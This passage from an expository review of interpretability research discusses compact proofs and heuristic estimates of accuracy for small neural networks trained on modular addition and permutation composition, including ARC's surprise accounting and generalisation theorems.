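The bounds are more than ten times the actual errors. Much of the difference comes from the uneven spacing of the phases. Where phases are crowded, the rectangles can be wider than the spaces between phases, which pushes later rectangles away from their own phases. A typical rectangle at frequency 12 is 0.054 radians wide. It adds 0.0015 to the bound if its phase is at its centre, and 0.014 if its phase is 0.1 radians beyond its edge. Before the half-circle step, the rectangles at this frequency contribute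 a total of 0.59, compared with about 0.17 for the same number of equal, evenly spaced neurons.

Even with 128 evenly spaced neurons, the bound would still be 18% of the integral's average size, while the true error would be below 0.1%. The bound is so much larger because the method assumes that h has its steepest slope everywhere and that every rectangle's error has the same sign. But h rises in some places and falls in others, so most of the errors cancel. Doubling the number of evenly spaced neurons halves the bound but cuts the true error to roughly a quarter.

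Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to this cancellation, which they can't yet calculate efficiently. They would like to centre each rectangle on its own phase and measure how much the overlaps between rectangles make up for the gaps next to them.

Closing the gap between the bound and the network's actual error probably requires both a better proof technique and a further fact about the network. At frequency 12, the bound is 70%, random phases would typically give an error of about 30%, and the network's error is 5%. Ordinary cancellation is enough to account for the drop from 70% to 30%, but the drop from 30% to 5% depends on how this network's phases and amplitudes are arranged, which is still unexplained.

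### Other networks and the undivided ReLU

Yip and colleagues also calculated bounds for the 100 networks in which every neuron's input and output frequencies match. For the 295 combinations of network and key frequency (out of 358) with small measured errors, the median bound was 0.40. This bound is absolute, so it should be compared with the integral's average size of 0.85, which is also the average error of always predicting zero. They call the 0.40 figure the "integral bound", a name they use elsewhere for the rectangles alone, so it may leave out the phase mismatch.

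They conclude that their method gives a non-vacuous bound whenever a network performs numerical integration. The figures support this for almost all of the 295 combinations, since 99% of the bounds were below 0.85. But choosing those 295 required measuring the errors on every input, which the proof is supposed to make unnecessary. The median also excludes the other 63 combinations, where the explanation fits less well.

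Bounding only the absolute-value half of the ReLU makes a large difference. In an appendix, Yip and colleagues apply the same method to the whole ReLU in their main network. The table gives absolute values.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best total bound | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Average size of the integral | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

At frequency 12, the bound is worse than predicting zero. At the other three frequencies, it is only 5% to 19% better. The linear half adds nothing to the integral, but the bound must still cover the errors from its rectangles.

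Treating the linear half separately is legitimate because its effect can be calculated for each of the 59 numbers instead of each of the 3,481 pairs. But the obvious way to do this takes about 59 passes through the layer's weights, so the claim of a linear-time bound fits the absolute-value half much better than the layer as a whole. The bound also covers one frequency at a time, and turning it into a guarantee about the network's answers would take several more terms.

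### Estimates instead of guarantees

Yip and colleagues say their approach is highly labour-intensive and needs automated tools to be practical. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) also names handwritten proofs as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks. It proposes basing the proofs on a sparse crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations of several layers with one shared list of features. Automation would save labour, but it wouldn't by itself stop worst-case errors from compounding.

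The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, proposes giving up the guarantee. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are too strict for large networks, because a proof must allow for every way the parts might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour being explained. It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros.

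A heuristic explanation gives a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, and the guess changes when somebody finds more. For the fraction of π's digits that are zero, the guess is one tenth. Another example from ARC is a sum of 20 terms, each with an expected value of 4.5. Once two of the terms are known to be 5 and 4, the estimate is 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. The figure of 30% for neurons with random phases is the same kind of estimate. It is closer to the truth than the proved bound, but unlike a valid bound, it could have been too low.

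ARC has also produced a heuristic explanation for the networks that find the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming their worst-case values. ARC reports that its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

ARC judges such explanations by surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. An explanation's total surprise is its own surprise (roughly, how many free choices or coincidences it contains) plus the surprise that remains once one accepts it. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations.

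| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so the final OR gate, which combines them, always outputs true. Here the best explanation is also a proof, but the method does not require a proof.

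The two parts of the total correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. An advantage over compact proofs is that both parts are in bits, so one can add them and rank explanations by a single number. But the number of bits depends on what one considers a typical circuit. For example, the OR gate takes one bit only if AND and OR are the only options and are equally likely.

If each of the 113 answers were equally likely on every pair, the surprise with no explanation for the 113-number network would be 12,769 × log₂ 113, or about 87,000 bits. An explanation of the network's accuracy based on waves would need a lower total. That total would include the surprise from the choice of key frequencies and from every coincidence in the weights, such as a neuron whose output phase is twice its input phase. Nobody seems to have calculated it.

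A more recent overview of research at ARC describes estimators that work from a network's weights and are meant to be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of compute. For one common type of network, ARC has an algorithm that does better than random sampling on average over random weights. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure that somebody has to find and describe to the estimator. According to the overview, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

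## Accuracy guarantees for whole networks

To guarantee accuracy, a proof has to add up the worst-case errors from everything that affects the scores, not just the ReLU layer, and show that the total is smaller than the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer.

### What the layer bounds would certify

Yip and colleagues do not compare their bounds with this lead, but their published figures for their main network (modulo 59, with key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22) allow a rough calculation. Suppose that each frequency contributes a cosine with weight 1, and leave out the pizza factor |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| for now. The right answer then scores 4, and its lead over an answer that is wrong by d is

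Σ [1 − cos(2πkd/59)], summed over k = 12, 18, 21 and 22.

The smallest lead over the 58 wrong answers is 2.11, at d = 19 in either direction. The table shows how this lead arises. Its last column gives the bounds for the absolute-value half of the ReLU (0.59, 0.41, 0.46 and 0.40) divided by 4/3, the integral's maximum, to put them on the same scale as the cosines.

| Frequency | Cosine for an answer 19 away | Contribution to the lead | Bound on the error of one score |
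|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 18 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 21 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 22 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.89 | 2.11 | 1.40 |

In the worst case, the right answer's score is 1.40 too low and the rival's is 1.40 too high. The combined error of about 2.8 is larger than the lead of 2.11. Without the pizza factor, the leads are the same for every pair of inputs, so a proof that doubles the bounds would not certify any pair.

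Doubling the bound overstates the possible error, because the same neurons produce both scores and the two worst cases can't happen together. For two answers that are d apart, the difference between a neuron's two output weights is also a wave, with 2|sin(πkd/59)| times the usual amplitude at frequency k. The error in the difference between the two scores is therefore at most the same multiple of the bound. At frequency 22, answers 19 apart are close together on the circle, so the multiplier is 0.53 instead of 2. Over all four frequencies, the possible error is 1.36, well below the lead of 2.11. The lead also exceeds the possible error at every other offset, by at least 0.75.

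The pizza factor adds a further difficulty because it multiplies both the lead and the error at each frequency, and it can almost eliminate the one frequency that separates two answers. If a and b differ by 4, the factor is only 0.027 at frequency 22, which best separates the right answer from answers 20 away. The lead shrinks to 0.34, less than the possible error of 0.38. The comparison fails only when a − b is 4 or −4, so it would certify 57 of the 59 possible differences, or about 97% of the pairs, if the weights were equal and nothing else in the network affected the scores.

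### The missing steps for modular addition

In an appendix on future work, Yip and colleagues list what else a proof would have to cover:

- the linear half of the ReLU at the main frequencies;
- everything else that reaches the neurons, including their biases and the parts of the embeddings outside the main waves;
- the contributions that bypass the MLP layer and go straight to the scores.

They propose writing every matrix as an idealised matrix plus noise and tracking how the noise affects the scores. The effect on a single ReLU neuron is easy to bound, since adding ε to its input changes its output by at most |ε|. The whole network is harder to bound because a worst-case proof must assume that the changes in all the neurons favour the same wrong answer.

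The secondary waves show how much this can weaken a proof. They are about 16% as large as the main waves, by the rough estimate from the regressions, and they mostly help the network. But a proof that used only their size would have to allow for them reducing the lead over answers 19 away by as much as 1.9, which is more than the 0.75 margin left in the earlier comparison. To avoid this, the proof would have to include the rule for their phases.

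The other missing step is a description of the network that a program can check quickly. Yip and colleagues expect it to consist of the key frequencies, the neurons grouped by frequency and ordered, a width and a phase for each neuron, the planes in which the embedding and output matrices place each circle, and the rotations and scalings that attention applies. They consider this relatively straightforward. They are less definite about the error terms, and ask what worst-case bounds one could prove with different amounts of computation.

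Nobody seems to have published the completed proof for this or any other network trained on modular addition. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines a general method that might apply. At each layer, it multiplies the error so far by the most that the layer can stretch any difference in its input, then adds the layer's own error. In an MLP layer, the new error comes from neurons that several features reach at once. But multiplying worst-case stretches is what made the bounds so loose for the networks that find the largest of four numbers.

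*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* proves that the ReLU networks it constructs from ideal waves approach 100% accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. In these networks, each neuron gets random phases for its waves in a and b, and its output phase is the sum of the two. In tests modulo 97, networks made of cosines averaged 74.8% accuracy with 128 neurons, 97.9% with 256 and 99.99% with 512.

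Turning this into a guarantee for a trained network would still require a bound on the distance between the trained weights and the ideal ones. Cosines may also be the wrong ideal, because the input weights in the study's trained networks looked more like square waves, which jump between two levels.

### How a network can compose permutations

Wu and colleagues obtained accuracy guarantees for whole networks on the related task of composing permutations. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and no attention. Each network receives two permutations of five objects, x and y, and must output the result of applying y and then x. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

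Their explanation uses sets of points that the permutations rearrange. The simplest set has five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, one for each object. Every permutation of the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the points. All the neurons that use this set share one direction in the four-dimensional space, and measuring the points along that direction gives five numbers, one for each point.

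The ideal version has one neuron for each of the 25 combinations of an object j and a place i, and each neuron works like those in the coset account. If y moves object j to place u, and x moves whatever is in place v to place i, the neuron's input is the number for v minus the number for u. When the input is positive, the neuron lowers the scores of all answers that move j to i, relative to the other answers.

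Each possible answer therefore collects a penalty from five neurons, one for each object. For the right answer, u and v are always the same, so the penalty is zero. For a wrong answer, u and v each take each of the five places once, so the five differences add up to zero. If the five numbers are different, the differences can't all be zero, so at least one is positive and the wrong answer gets a penalty.

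Suppose the numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. An answer whose only error is swapping two places with neighbouring numbers gets a penalty of 2, while one that reverses all five places gets 12. The penalty depends only on how the answer differs from the right one, not on x or y, a property Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance. The right answer therefore has the same lead on all 14,400 pairs.

The trained networks combine several such circuits. Some use larger sets of points, and a circuit with ten points needs 100 neurons instead of 25. This explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The smallest set has five points for the common kind and ten for the rare kind.

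### From the explanation to a proof

The program that calculates the guarantee takes a trained network and a list of labels as input. The labels assign each neuron to a set of points and to a pair of points within that set.

1. It checks that the permutations really do rearrange each set of points, that every pair of points has the same total weight, and that the neurons for each set share one direction.
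2. It builds an idealised network that follows the labels exactly.
3. It calculates the idealised network's smallest lead. Because of bi-equivariance, a single pair of inputs is enough.
4. For every pair of inputs, it bounds how much the real scores can differ from the idealised ones.
5. It counts the pairs on which the lead is larger than this bound. The real network must answer those pairs correctly.

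Because step 4 uses the real weights, false labels can loosen the guarantee but can't make it false.

This program still runs the hidden layer on every pair of inputs. It saves computation at the output matrix, where it multiplies the overall size of the error in the activations by the overall size of the output weights instead of calculating 120 scores. The number of operations grows with the square of the number of permutations instead of the cube. With 128 neurons, that is on the order of 1.8 million operations instead of 221 million. The measured saving was much smaller. The program took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the full network on every input.

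These times exclude the search for the labels. Wu and colleagues found one step of that search fragile, so they ran it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. Labels found this way give an equally valid guarantee, but finding the guarantee takes longer than 0.75 seconds.

### Results for the permutations of five objects

The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The bounds cluster near 100% and at 0%, and their average is 50.4%. Wu and colleagues examined the weights and judged that 55 networks fit the explanation. The average bound for those 55 is 91.7%, which accounts for the entire overall average, so the bounds for the remaining 45 networks must be practically zero. All 100 networks are in fact almost perfectly accurate.

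The networks that don't fit the explanation differ from it in one or both of two ways. In some, the neurons for one set of points don't share a single direction, so the lead varies between pairs of inputs. These networks also have a higher loss and larger weights, and Wu and colleagues think training left them at a poor solution. In some, certain pairs of points have no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum with the neurons it has, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

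Wu and colleagues count these failures in the method's favour, because failing to prove bounds showed them that their explanation was incomplete. That seems fair. The networks that lack a bound still answer correctly, and the individual neurons in all 100 networks have the properties that both earlier groups reported, so an analysis of single neurons alone would have missed the difference.

The earlier explanations did much worse. Wu and colleagues wrote a second program, based on the coset account of Stander and colleagues, that idealises a network by averaging its weights over each coset. It guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. The idealised networks did score the right answer above the others, but the real scores could always differ from the idealised ones by more than that margin.

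The coset account specifies when a neuron's input should be zero but not what it should be otherwise, so the proof has to assume the least favourable values. The account also omits the constants that the networks add to their scores. Wu and colleagues trained networks without those constants to remove this disadvantage, but the bounds were still 0%.

They object that the matrix account of Chughtai and colleagues, which also gave no useful bound, treats the ReLU step as a black box. The 2023 analysis of modular addition does not explain that step either, so it would probably also fail as the basis of an accuracy proof.

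The 0% is not strong evidence against the coset account, though. Wu and colleagues point out that some of their worst-case assumptions about it may have been harsher than necessary.

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of converting their accuracy proof into a bound on the loss, but neither gave a meaningful result, even for the networks that fit. A similar proof for the 113-number network might therefore certify its answers without giving a bound close to its actual loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

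### Why the proof doesn't carry over to addition

Wu and colleagues also obtained useful bounds for some networks trained on the permutations of four objects and on the even permutations of five. The explanation failed for 48% of the networks trained on the first task and 78% of those trained on the second. They reported no bound for modular addition. They trained 128 networks to add modulo 53, but used them only to repeat the interventions of Stander and colleagues.

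Their proof would need substantial changes for addition. Modulo a prime p, adding 1 rotates the circle of any frequency by a fraction of a turn, and a point returns to its starting place only after p steps. The smallest set of points that these rotations rearrange therefore has p points. A full circuit would need p² neurons, or 3,481 for p = 59, but the networks have 512. Wu and colleagues note that addition networks use a single sum over phases instead of a sum over pairs of points, which leaves the pizza factor in the scores.

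Because of that factor, the right answer's lead depends on a − b, so checking one pair of inputs isn't enough. Checking one pair for each possible difference would be, and that takes 59 checks, far fewer than the 3,481 needed to cover every pair. Bounding the distance between the idealised and the real network is a bigger obstacle than this loss of symmetry. For addition, the idealised network would have to include the uneven phases and the secondary waves.

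### Guarantees from the training data

Some theorems guarantee accuracy on modular addition without explaining how the network adds. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons and no biases. They asked how many training examples a network needs before good performance on them implies good performance on the rest.

Early in training, the weights of a wide network have moved so little that the network behaves like a simpler model with fixed features. Researchers call this the kernel regime. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a network in this regime can't generalise on modular addition unless it has trained on at least a fixed share of all possible examples, however large p is. The proof relies on a symmetry. At the start, the network contains no information about the order of the numbers, so relabelling them at random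 wouldn't change how well it trains.

After the network leaves this regime, far fewer examples can be enough. Mohamadi and colleagues measure a network's complexity by its largest weight. If the right answer leads on the training pairs by a margin that is large relative to this weight, the network also gets most other pairs right. The number of training pairs this takes grows roughly as p^(5/3), out of p² in total, so the necessary share shrinks as p grows. The theorem gives only a growth rate, so it doesn't establish whether 3,830 pairs are enough modulo 113.

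Applying such a theorem requires only the largest weight, the margin on the training pairs and the number of those pairs. It doesn't use the frequencies or phases, so two networks that add in completely different ways would get the same guarantee if those three quantities were equal. Such a bound can help explain why a network generalises, but its tightness doesn't measure how well anyone understands the algorithm.

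Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that networks with suitably small weights exist for a version of the task in which the network classifies a proposed sum as correct or incorrect. They found such networks by gradient descent with a small penalty on the largest weight. They used the same architecture as Gromov, but note in a footnote that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's closed-form solution.
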